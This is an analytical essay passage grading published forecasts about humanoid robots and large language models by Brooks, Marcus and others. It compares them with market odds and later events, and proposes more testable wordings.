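The most informed disagreement came from a commenter under the essay who apparently worked at Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot called Digit. The commenter wrote that older versions stored energy in fibreglass springs, but that the motors can now imitate springs. Digit currently works in an area closed to people, and the commenter called a 24-month plan for a Digit that could safely leave that area "a conservative timeline". Brooks, who had once been too close to a Digit when it fell, advised the commenter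 not to expect it that soon. Counting from the essay, the 24 months end in autumn 2027, so readers can check this claim long before most of Brooks's.

### What humanoids do for a living

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence task by task for the research institute Epoch AI. They counted only robots that act without human control, excluding teleoperated robots and those that repeat a fixed script. They distinguish between what robots can do in a demonstration and what they do at work.

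| Robot | Task | Setting | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting parcels | One-hour uncut demonstration | 95%, by the company's count | About four times slower than a worker |
| CATL's humanoids | Plugging connectors into battery packs | Factory | 99%, by the company's count | As fast as a person, according to the company |
| Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm | Picking and storing goods | Warehouse | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to a person |
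| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which has no legs | Unloading boxes | Warehouse | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Apparently faster than a person |

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, is the most awkward case for Brooks. Its connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid companies' robots "have not demonstrated any practical work". If CATL's figures are accurate, that statement was too sweeping or soon became so. CATL's robots could also disprove the essay's claim that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A grader would need to know whether the robots save CATL money, since a company that wants to look advanced may keep using them even if they don't.

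The rest of the evidence mostly supports Brooks. The robots with the best records at work are specialised machines, and Rivière and Denain conclude that a human shape is rarely the best one for industrial jobs. They say most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects are "largely in the lab". Some robot makers agree. Brooks quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which the head of Weave Robotics compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

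Speed may matter less than Brooks suggests. In January 2026 he complained that the robots grasped objects too slowly to be useful. A reader of his essay had argued that a robot working around the clock could replace a person even at a third of the person's speed, and Rivière and Denain make the same point. They add that a household robot could take five times as long as its owner and still be useful if it worked while the owner was out.

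The main question about home robots is whether a person is controlling them. Brooks says that every company planning to put humanoids in customers' homes intends to have people operate them remotely, and that all the manipulation he knew of at live demonstrations was also teleoperated. An operator who moves a robot's arms is doing the housework, unlike Waymo's remote helpers, who leave the driving to the car. A grader should therefore exclude teleoperated robots when judging Brooks's predictions, but count robots that learned from teleoperation and now work alone. Marcus, too, expected many demonstrations of domestic humanoids in 2026 but few products.

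Humanoids made much faster progress in athletics. More than 2,000 competed in Beijing in August 2026, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), and the winner of the 100 metres finished in under nine seconds. Ibrahim and Chan (2026), in *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*, reported that robots beat Usain Bolt's world record on the opening day. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) noted that the competitors struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. After a robot beat the human half-marathon record in April, Brooks had warned that people who see a machine do one thing well assume it has a person's general competence, as Scientific American reported. The robots' sprinting also does not address his worry about safety, because a robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its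 speed.

### Has anyone demonstrated the home robot?

In January 2026 Brooks said that no home robot had been shown navigating a cluttered home and dealing with "even a single step". In July he repeated that no one had demonstrated this in a laboratory. He dismissed the humanoid companies' films as theatre because the "homes" in them were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around.

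That description doesn't fit all the research. Rivière and Denain found that Physical Intelligence's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. Of six household tasks, these were the only two for which anyone had shown this ability. But the company's mobile robots roll on wheels and can't climb steps, so they don't meet the 2018 description. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner can't climb steps either, though Brooks praised how well both find their way around a house.

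Four-legged robots come closest to contradicting Brooks, since they can climb stairs. He excludes the small ones because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing in a home except scramble about. But his 2018 prediction requires only that a robot can "navigate around" a home, not that it be useful or safe around children. If a four-legged robot had navigated a good variety of cluttered homes with steps before 2026, a strict grader would have to mark the laboratory date as too pessimistic. Brooks's better objection, in the same scorecard, is that these robots are wider than people, slip, and can't open unfamiliar doors. The original wording included narrow gaps, and doors are hard to avoid in "just about any US home". Neither Brooks nor Rivière and Denain describe a robot that has managed steps, clutter and narrow gaps across many homes, so his prediction stands, with some doubt about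 the four-legged robots.

Brooks's July post describes a possible counterexample to his delivery prediction. In 2019 a large American carmaker and a humanoid company released a film of a robot getting out of a van, climbing three steps and leaving a parcel at the front door. If that counts as a laboratory demonstration, it came six years before the earliest date Brooks had given. He called it one of the first pieces of humanoid theatre and wrote that robots were still not much closer to doing it in reality. He is probably right to exclude it, because the prediction requires the robot to put the parcel inside the door, and a promotional film is poor evidence that a robot can do something more than once. The wheeled robots that deliver food in several cities don't qualify either, because the customer has to come out and unload them.

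Brooks judged elder-care robots more strictly as 2026 went on. In January he acknowledged that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots helping with single tasks. In July he said there was no "solid demonstration", meaning one that works repeatedly, of any single task. This doesn't affect the grade, because his 2018 prediction was about a robot that helps with several tasks, and he said then that single-purpose machines might come first.

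### What would refute the prediction for 2036

In March 2025, Brooks made a new prediction about humanoids, to run until 1 January 2036. He wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He added that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems".

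In 2018 he expected dexterous hands to be generally available by 2040, adding "I hope!" That prediction and this one can both be right only if the hands arrive between 2036 and 2040, or if he would call a hand "dexterous" even when it is pathetic beside a human one.

"Pathetic" has no agreed meaning, and Brooks has already said that dexterity may "improve markedly" by 2036 without proving him wrong. He could make the prediction testable by naming tasks. His scorecard suggests two, picking up things the robot can't see and handling several small objects at once in one hand. Holson's fifteen tasks would provide more, as would the harder ones he has set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, starting with catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away. Brooks could hardly go on calling robot dexterity pathetic if, before 2036, a customer could buy or hire a robot that did nearly all of these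 tasks in an unfamiliar home, without an operator, at least half as fast as a person and with 95 per cent success. A laboratory robot with the same skills wouldn't refute him, because he specified "deployable" dexterity. A machine that does one job superbly wouldn't either, because he expects specialised grippers to do well.

The safety half has a clearer test, which is whether regulators allow full-size walking humanoids to work within reach of people with no barrier between them. A wheeled humanoid would not count, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels. The exception for new mechanical systems is harder to apply. If regulators approve a Digit whose motors imitate springs, Brooks could call it the new kind of machine he had in mind, while Agility could call it an existing machine with better control. Unless Brooks says before any approval whether such a robot falls under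 the exception, he will have to define the exception and grade the prediction at the same time, as he did with Waymo's remote helpers.

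## Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 and the dispute over their grades

Marcus predicts what AI companies will do within a year or so, and his predictions come due much sooner than most of Brooks's. On Christmas Day 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, made seven "dark predictions" about the company's next large model. He expected GPT-4 to amaze people and to eclipse ChatGPT, but he also expected the following:

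- It would still make foolish mistakes that nobody could fully anticipate.
- Its reasoning about physical, psychological and mathematical matters would stay unreliable, above all in long and complex scenarios, and nobody could trust its medical advice.
- It would still hallucinate, meaning that it would produce fluent falsehoods, and its guardrails would be too weak for some requests and too strict for others.
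- Developers could not reliably connect its output to other programs, such as databases and virtual assistants.
- It would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Without outside aids it could not beat Meta's program Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot.
- Making such systems follow human values would remain an unsolved problem, and people would find hidden biases in GPT-4 within days or months.
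- Trustworthy AGI would need more structured systems, with language models as only one part. Historians writing in 2043 would conclude that the field had at first relied too much on language models.

Two years later, Marcus judged in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that these predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the one about AGI's eventual design still pending. He was pleased enough with the original essay to republish it before GPT-5 came out, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and changing little else. He added that he had been "right on the money then".

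Most of the list deserves to be marked correct, but in much of it Marcus predicted only that ChatGPT's known faults would persist. He was responding to what he called tremendous optimism in the AI community, so the predictions were somewhat bolder than they look now. He also applied them to all the models of 2024, though he needed to defend them only for GPT-4. But words such as "reliably" have no threshold, so almost any error by a model confirms the predictions that use them. The weakest prediction is the one about connecting models to other programs. By 2024 developers were doing this routinely, and that August OpenAI introduced a setting that forces a model's output into a format the developer specifies. A model can still fill that format with wrong values, so Marcus could fairly claim half a point.

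### The list of March 2024

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year in a tweet. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level and "no massive advance", by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He predicted price wars and said that nobody would have much of a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. He also expected no robust solution to hallucinations, "modest lasting corporate adoption", and modest profits, "split 7-10 ways".

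In his review around New Year 2025, Marcus wrote that all seven predictions were "pretty much right on the money". He added "a possible asterisk" for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released or opened to wide scrutiny. Otherwise, he saw many models at GPT-4's level with incremental changes, and nothing that OpenAI considered worthy of the name GPT-5.

Marcus chose these seven as "perhaps the core set" of his predictions after he knew how the year had gone. The same review mentions two others that turned out less well. He had predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, which he now called overstated and worth partial credit. He had also doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and he admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" after it raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. If a grader added these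 two predictions, at half a point and zero, his score would fall from 7 out of 7 to 7.5 out of 9, or 83 per cent. To his credit, Marcus reported both misses, but the "seven out of seven" score leaves them out.

### Habryka's inversion test

In 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Marcus asked Oliver Habryka to critique the seven grades. Habryka runs an online forum popular with people who expect AI to advance quickly. He wrote the inverse of each prediction, judged which version fitted the events better, and gave each prediction a mark from 0 to 1.

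| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's inverse | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance | A massive advance in the leading models | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't often have to cut prices to stay competitive | 1 |
| Very little moat | A leading company can make a lot of money without worrying much about competitors | 0.8 |
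| No robust solution to hallucinations | None given, as he thought the prediction plainly correct | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost no adoption, or some of the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with very few or very many companies making most of the profit | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.25 |

Habryka thought somebody could argue for a score of 4 out of 7, but that 5 would be "seriously stretching things". Three predictions, on a massive advance, adoption and profits, account for 2.9 points of the 3.75-point gap between his total and Marcus's.

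Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and suspected motivated reasoning. He said anyone could find faults in almost any set of predictions this way, and that he would gladly answer a balanced investigation of his whole record, going back to a 1998 article.

The inversion test is useful for short predictions like these because the grader has to say what a phrase such as "very little moat" rules out. If the inverse fits the year equally well, the prediction was not very informative. But the result depends on how the grader words the inverse. Strictly, the opposite of "very little moat" is only that companies have some moat, whereas Habryka described leaders who hardly need to worry about competition. The real companies fell somewhere in between. Habryka noted that the same companies had stayed in the race for years and had so far defended their positions, so Marcus might have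 lost more than 0.2 points under a stricter inverse. Habryka also changed his inverse of the prediction about a massive advance after a reader suggested simpler wording.

The test also takes no account of difficulty. Marcus got a full point for his prediction about hallucinations, which required only that an already notorious problem continue. He got another for predicting price wars, although Habryka thought the term was too loosely defined to judge properly and had expected even more competition. One reader would have marked that prediction false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month, as it had in 2023. Another participant replied that subscribers now got something wildly better for that price, which was also about 10 per cent lower after inflation.

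### How many models reached GPT-4's level?

Habryka took his evidence on the number of models from Epoch AI, which lists models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. It found 33 models over the threshold and another 22 that it thought were probably under but could not rule out. The 33 include models from 2023 and 2025, so Habryka listed only the 20 he dated to 2024, which came from 11 companies. He concluded that Marcus had guessed too low.

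A stricter count would remove five models from Habryka's list, leaving 15 from ten companies. Inflection-2 dates from 2023, and OpenAI and Google did not release o3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro until 2025. Epoch thinks that o1-mini probably falls below the threshold. Inflection-2.5 would also fall below it if its developer was right that it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

Fifteen models is still too many for Marcus's range, but ten companies would just fit. He may have been thinking of companies, since he gave the same "7-10" for the number of ways that profits would split. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch notes that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with about 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but its test scores matched what Epoch's method predicts for a model trained with nearly twice as many. Counting such models by their performance would bring the number of companies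 to at least 11. The prediction therefore fails narrowly if Marcus meant companies and clearly if he meant models, and 0.35 seems a fair mark.

Marcus conceded that the range "was an underestimate" but thought Habryka had ignored the context. As he remembered it, only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and people were surprised to hear that they would become widespread. By Epoch's measure, at least seven models had already passed the threshold by 10 March 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. Some of the seven were probably weaker than GPT-4, but Marcus's count of about two is still too low.

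One reader attributed the dispute to different expectations in Habryka's and Marcus's circles. According to the reader, many people in Habryka's circle already believed by mid-2023 that dozens of GPT-4-level models would soon exist, because they had looked at how many chips Nvidia was planning to make. To them "7-10" sounded cautious. The people around Marcus apparently expected far fewer, so the same numbers sounded ambitious to them, and he could reasonably claim credit for doing better than they did. A grader can't settle which baseline to use without a record of what informed people were saying in March 2024. The prediction fails with either baseline, though, because Marcus gave an upper limit. The same reader pointed out that he would have won the point if he had written "7+".

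### A massive advance without GPT-5

Habryka gave Marcus no credit for predicting "no massive advance" because 2024 was the year of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. He considered them the biggest advance since about the transformer. He also counted o3, since OpenAI had published its test results in December and had probably almost finished training it. He thought the prediction was about progress in the technology, regardless of what companies were selling by the end of the year.

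This mark annoyed Marcus most. He said he had taken a risk by using GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, and that Habryka had given him no credit when it did not appear. OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 until August 2025.

The prediction contains two conditions. "No GPT-5" was true, but "no massive advance" was false if reasoning models count. The wording supports Habryka's reading, because Marcus put GPT-5 in brackets to explain the main claim. One reader observed that, on this wording, Marcus could have been right even if GPT-5 had been released, as long as it was disappointing, and wrong even if it hadn't, as long as another model was a great leap. Another reader pointed out that grading by whether GPT-5 was released makes the grade depend on branding, since OpenAI could have made the prediction false by calling one of its existing reasoning models GPT-5. The same reader thought that half a point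 would also be reasonable.

Readers also disagreed about how large the advance was. One cited o1-pro, a slow and expensive model that OpenAI released in December 2024. It was far ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on difficult questions in science, mathematics and competitive programming. Another had found that reasoning models failed at his own tasks in much the same ways as earlier models. A third pointed to reports that the version of o3 OpenAI announced in 2024 was a different model from the one it released in 2025, so nobody outside the company knew how good the first had been. He still thought the year's progress was probably comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggested a mark between 0 and 0.2. Habryka agreed that 0.2 would be fine.

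Marcus had a better defence than the absence of a model called GPT-5. In his list for 2025 he described a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap "across the board", and wrote that models like o1 were very good at some tasks but only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. The only test results available for o1-pro in 2024 were OpenAI's own, in science, mathematics and programming. If he had written "across the board" in March 2024, he could have argued that gains in those subjects did not meet the definition. But the reader who cited o1-pro tested it in 2025 on Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle, and found a great improvement there too, which weakens this defence. Marcus also published the phrase only as the year was ending, so an outside grader should give it little weight. A mark of 0.2 or 0.3 would give him some credit for GPT-5's failure to appear while still taking the main claim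 into account.

### What the markets expected

Marcus said "practically everybody" had thought GPT-5 was imminent, while Habryka did not believe anyone in late 2023 expected it within a few months. Readers checked both claims against forecasting sites, where people estimate or bet on the chances of future events.

| Time of forecast | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 2–7% chance of GPT-5 in 2023 |
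| December 2023 | 62% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 |
| January 2024 | 76% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 |
| May 2024 | Median date of December 2024 |
| September 2024 | 23–25% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 |
| December 2024 | 3–4% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 |

Readers reported the January and May figures in the discussion. The later ones come from Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. In September 2024 Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* stood at 23 per cent for a release before January, and a similar question stood at 25 per cent. By December the second question had fallen to 4 per cent, according to another copy of the Manifold page. The monthly series listed in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* resolved "no" for every date in 2024. On Metaculus, the user H559 (2023) posted *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* the day after GPT-4 came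 out. About 1,200 people made forecasts, and the question resolved on 7 August 2025.

Both men were partly right, because they had different periods in mind. As Habryka said, hardly anybody in late 2023 expected GPT-5 before the end of that year. But in the months around Marcus's tweet, forecasters gave GPT-5 about an even chance or better of appearing in 2024. Marcus was therefore right about something informed people doubted at the time, although "practically everybody" is an exaggeration, since the market gave him a 25% chance of being right.

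Marcus's tweet also came three months before two interviews that suggested a longer wait for GPT-5. The blogger Allen Pike cited them in 2024, noting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been hinting at GPT-5 that year. In June the investor Nat Friedman said that new models of this kind take about three years, which pointed to early 2026. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave a timeline that pointed to the end of 2025.

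But Marcus predicted either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, which made his prediction safer than the market odds suggest. Suppose that forecasters in January gave GPT-5 a 76 per cent chance of arriving in 2024, and that it had a one in four chance of disappointing people if it arrived. His prediction would then have had a 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.43 chance of being right, slightly less than even.

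Some readers thought the markets had nearly been right. One argued that OpenAI had intended GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, to be GPT-5. Another saw no evidence for this and said that GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, while each earlier whole-number version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

### "Modest" adoption and "modest" profits

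Marcus predicted modest corporate adoption of AI but did not say what level would count as modest. Habryka marked the prediction "extremely false" because every corporation seemed to be trying to put AI into its products, even in slow-moving industries. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption", and he cited surveys of firms that had not got the returns they expected. Several readers agreed with him. Others objected that he had predicted modest adoption and had said nothing about returns.

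One reader quoted surveys in which business use of AI grew quickly between 2023 and 2024. The annual growth rate was 78 per cent in the US Census Bureau's survey, 73 per cent in the Chamber of Commerce's and 38 per cent in the American Bar Association's. The consultancy Bain found that the average number of uses in production had doubled in 14 months. These figures support Habryka on how fast adoption grew, but a grader can't work out from growth rates how many firms had adopted AI. A share that rises from 4 to 7 per cent has grown by 75 per cent, but many people would still call 7 per cent modest.

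The word "lasting" is also ambiguous. Habryka took the phrase to mean adoption that was both modest and lasting. He accepted that Marcus might have meant that only a modest amount of the adoption would last, which he said was less clear-cut. Nobody could grade that second version at the end of 2024, when most of the projects were less than two years old, so under it the prediction should have stayed open instead of getting Marcus's full mark or Habryka's zero. A reader suggested looking for firms that try a technology in one warehouse, extend it through the building and then start on a second. Habryka thought this sensible but knew of no suitable data.

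The argument over profits was about which companies to count. Habryka included the whole industry and pointed out that Nvidia, which makes the chips, was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations. He wrote that anyone who had used the prediction as investment advice would have been "extremely burned". Marcus replied that Habryka was inventing his own definition. In his review, Marcus had already excluded hardware companies "of course", though the tweet did not mention them. One of Marcus's critics agreed that he had clearly not meant the people "selling the shovels". The rest of the list supports that reading, since it is about models and their makers.

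Marcus's definition still does not make the prediction right. He wrote in his own review that most of the companies involved had so far lost money, so they did not make even modest profits. He also does not name seven to ten companies that shared any profits. But he was right that selling models would not be very lucrative in 2024. That was probably his main point, and it deserves more than the 0.1 Habryka gave it. In his list for 2025, Marcus used the safer wording "modest or nonexistent".

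### A version that both men would grade alike

Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 is the easiest to make precise, because betting sites had already defined the event. Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* gives the rules of two of them. Kalshi would count only a model that OpenAI named GPT-5, and excluded a "spiritual successor" to GPT-4 under another name. Polymarket would also count a model that was to GPT-4 what GPT-4 had been to GPT-3. A trader also noticed that one site's rules used the word "created" and the other's used "announced". The same ambiguity caused the trouble over o3, which OpenAI announced in one year and released in the next.

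Using Kalshi's rule on names and requiring a release, Marcus could have written:

> OpenAI will not release a model named GPT-5 to the public before 1 January 2025. Announcements, private tests and successors with other names do not count. The grade will depend on OpenAI's own statements. The probability is 80 per cent.

Marcus and Habryka would both have had to mark this correct, whatever they thought of reasoning models. Readers could also have compared Marcus with other forecasters. With a forecast of 80 per cent, his Brier score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The market price that a reader reported for January implied a 24 per cent chance of no release, which scores (0.24 − 1)² = 0.58, and even odds would have scored 0.25.

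Marcus would have needed a separate entry for "no massive advance", naming the tests and the scores that would count as massive. If he had chosen tests in science, mathematics or programming, he would probably have been wrong, given o1-pro's results in those subjects. A reader suggested the safer prediction that no model released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale training on text. The reader thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but that few people he knew would have disputed it. Its precise wording would have settled the grade, but it would have earned Marcus much less credit than his bet against GPT-5.

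## Marcus's twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus put seventeen of his predictions for 2025 under "high confidence", six under "medium confidence" and two under "low confidence, but worth discussing". In his March 2024 tweet, he had given seven predictions equal weight, so nobody could tell which ones he would defend hardest. The three tiers at least let readers check whether the predictions he was surest of did better than the others.

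The total of twenty-five depends on how Marcus grouped his predictions. In the last high-confidence entry, he stands by "all three predictions" he made an hour before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so a grader could also count twenty-seven. The day after the announcement, Marcus (2024) reviewed those three in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*. He had predicted that people would be amazed, that they would not get to try the model themselves, and that it would be reliable only on some kinds of problem. The first two had already come true when he published his list for 2025, so they can't count as forecasts of that year.

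### The high-confidence predictions regraded

In this table, a prediction counts as right only if every claim in it held, and as undecidable if a fair grader couldn't settle one of its claims from the wording. The last column gives a judgement on whether informed people who expected fast progress would have made the same prediction in January 2025.

| Prediction for 2025 | Evidence at the end of the year | Grade | Would rivals have agreed? |
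|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | AI still couldn't do most human work unaided | Right | Mostly |
| No single system solves more than four Marcus–Brundage tasks | Perhaps one solved | Right | Yes |
| AI models bring modest profits or none | Few AI companies besides Nvidia made a profit | Right | Yes |
| The US protects consumers little, and much of the world looks to Europe | Little US protection; the EU moved to delay its own rules | Undecidable ("look to Europe") | On the US only |
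| AI safety institutes advise but have little legal power | They had little | Right | Yes |
| AI remains unreliable | It did | Right | Yes |
| Hallucinations continue | They did, in GPT-5 too | Right | Yes |
| Reasoning errors continue | They did | Right | Yes |
| Agents get endless hype but are unreliable outside very narrow uses | Useful coding agents, poor general ones | Right | Divided |
| No humanoid comes close to Rosie, the robot housekeeper in *The Jetsons* | Demonstrations and early prototypes | Right | Yes |
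| OpenAI previews products long before they are solid and affordable | o3 took about four months; GPT-5 came out on the day of its announcement | Undecidable ("solid") | Unclear |
| Few if any radiologists lose their jobs to AI | No sign of such losses | Right | Yes |
| Driverless cars serve a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Waymo in five US cities; large services in China | Undecidable ("the West") | On the number of cities |
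| Copyright lawsuits continue | They did | Right | Yes |
| Power use rises, and few AI companies are open about theirs | Use rose; Google and Mistral published some figures | Undecidable ("transparent") | On the rise |
| AI replaces less than 10 per cent of the workforce, probably less than 5 | No sign of losses on that scale | Right | Yes |
| The three claims about o3 | Two settled in 2024; o3 proved unreliable | Right | Yes |

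Thirteen predictions are right, four are undecidable and none is clearly wrong. Marcus could claim an accuracy of 76 to 100 per cent, depending on how he treated the undecidable four. His own count of sixteen out of seventeen, or 94 per cent, is within that range.

Marcus did not say which prediction he had missed, so readers can't check whether he graded himself too harshly. In the same post he claimed success on AGI, the Marcus–Brundage tasks, profits, hallucinations, reliability and agents, so the miss must be one of the other eleven. The most likely is the one about regulation. He predicted that the world would look to Europe for guidance, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties in its own AI law. Another candidate is the prediction about driverless cars. The Chinese company Baidu ran a large driverless service in cities such as Wuhan, which counts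 against him if "the West" means Western countries, and Waymo had just expanded to Atlanta, which counts against him if it means the western United States.

The last column of the table matters more than the grades because it shows that informed opinion was clearly split on only one of the thirteen correct predictions, the one about agents. A commenter on a forum for tracking AI forecasts had expected this. He thought that people who believed AGI was near would either agree with most of the list or find it too vague to grade.

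### No AGI, and the people who expected it

Marcus's main opponent on AGI was Musk, who based his guess about the end of 2025 on his claim, made in the spring of 2024, that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing about tenfold every nine months. Marcus (2024) publicly disagreed in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million.

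Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected and graded forecasts that had come due. She marked Musk's "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make such a claim hard to evaluate. She also marked as false a programmer's prediction that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, on which he had offered to bet up to $100,000. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. But she warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from AI. It is therefore fairly easy to make more accurate predictions than theirs.

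Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and takes the risk of very rapid advances seriously, is a better comparison. At the end of 2025 she thought that if the AI companies fired their technical staff and left the research to AI, progress would "basically grind to a halt". She was also fairly sure that AI could not yet organise a birthday party for about twenty children on a budget and within the children's dietary restrictions. Marcus and Cotra disagree about later years, but they would have graded this prediction the same way.

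### Three predictions about one fault

Marcus listed unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors as separate high-confidence predictions, and all three were right. In OpenAI's own tests, published when it released o3 in April 2025, the model made up answers to about a third of a set of questions about people, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor o1. Marcus wrote at the end of the year that GPT-5 had not solved the problem either.

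Marcus's predictions about bad reasoning, invented facts and unreliability overlap, because a model that reasons badly or invents facts is also unreliable. Grading them as three hits therefore mostly counts one fact three times. He said only that each fault would "continue to haunt" the technology, so each prediction would have failed only if the fault had nearly vanished.

Naming a particular error is much riskier. In 2023, Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for a sequence of exactly twenty words in which certain words repeat a set number of times in a row. She thought AI might solve that puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models. Her prediction came from the same doubt about language models as Marcus's, but it could fail because she had said what kind of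 problem she meant.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as booking a hotel, without a person directing each step. Marcus's prediction about agents was his best of the year. Newport recalls the industry's forecasts from early 2025 in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Altman believed agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

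Newport concludes that none of this happened. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the decade of the agent" would be more accurate. Newport interviewed Marcus for the magazine article behind the post, so his verdict isn't wholly independent, but the menu failure and Karpathy's remark don't depend on Marcus.

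The exception is programming. Newport himself calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, impressively adept. A software developer replied that almost everything in his own work had changed within a few years, and another reader thought agents had gone from barely useful to "actually quite competent" during 2025. Marcus had allowed for success in "very narrow use cases", but few people would describe an industry as large as software that way.

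He doesn't need that exception. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result at the end of 2025 on the tests of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. It could do about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours. An employer would not call a programmer who failed at the other half reliable. Taylor also rejected Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. She considered it false in the sense that matters, because the number of lines is a poor measure.

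Marcus deserves credit here, but the forecasts used as a baseline came from Altman, Weil and Benioff, who all had agents to sell. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and forecasters with nothing to sell were probably less hopeful.

### Profits and revenue

Marcus worded his 2025 prediction about profits to exclude chip companies. This safer prediction proved right, but OpenAI would have agreed with it, since by Marcus's own account the company did not expect to make a profit until at least 2029.

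Marcus made no prediction about revenue, which was the surprise of 2025. Cotra did. In a December 2024 survey by the forecasting group Sage, she predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue times twelve) would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion, and she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question. A friend of hers thought the 2024 figure was really about $6.4 billion. In that case her forecast was still too low, but revenue grew a little less than fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold.

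Revenue growth is consistent with Marcus's view, since a company can sell far more each year and still lose money on every sale. But someone who read only his list would have expected a disappointing year for the AI business and would have missed revenue, the figure that changed fastest. Cotra reported that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and too pessimistic about money. This was more useful to her readers than a high score would have been, because they know which way to adjust her next forecasts.

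### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus's prediction about tasks refers to a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which come from Marcus's earlier proposals for testing AGI and exclude anything that needs a robot.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters and plot twists |
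| | Answer questions of the same kind about a new novel |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations |
| | Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert |
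| The most proficient people | Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| | Write screenplays that could win an Oscar |
| | Make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize |
| | Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

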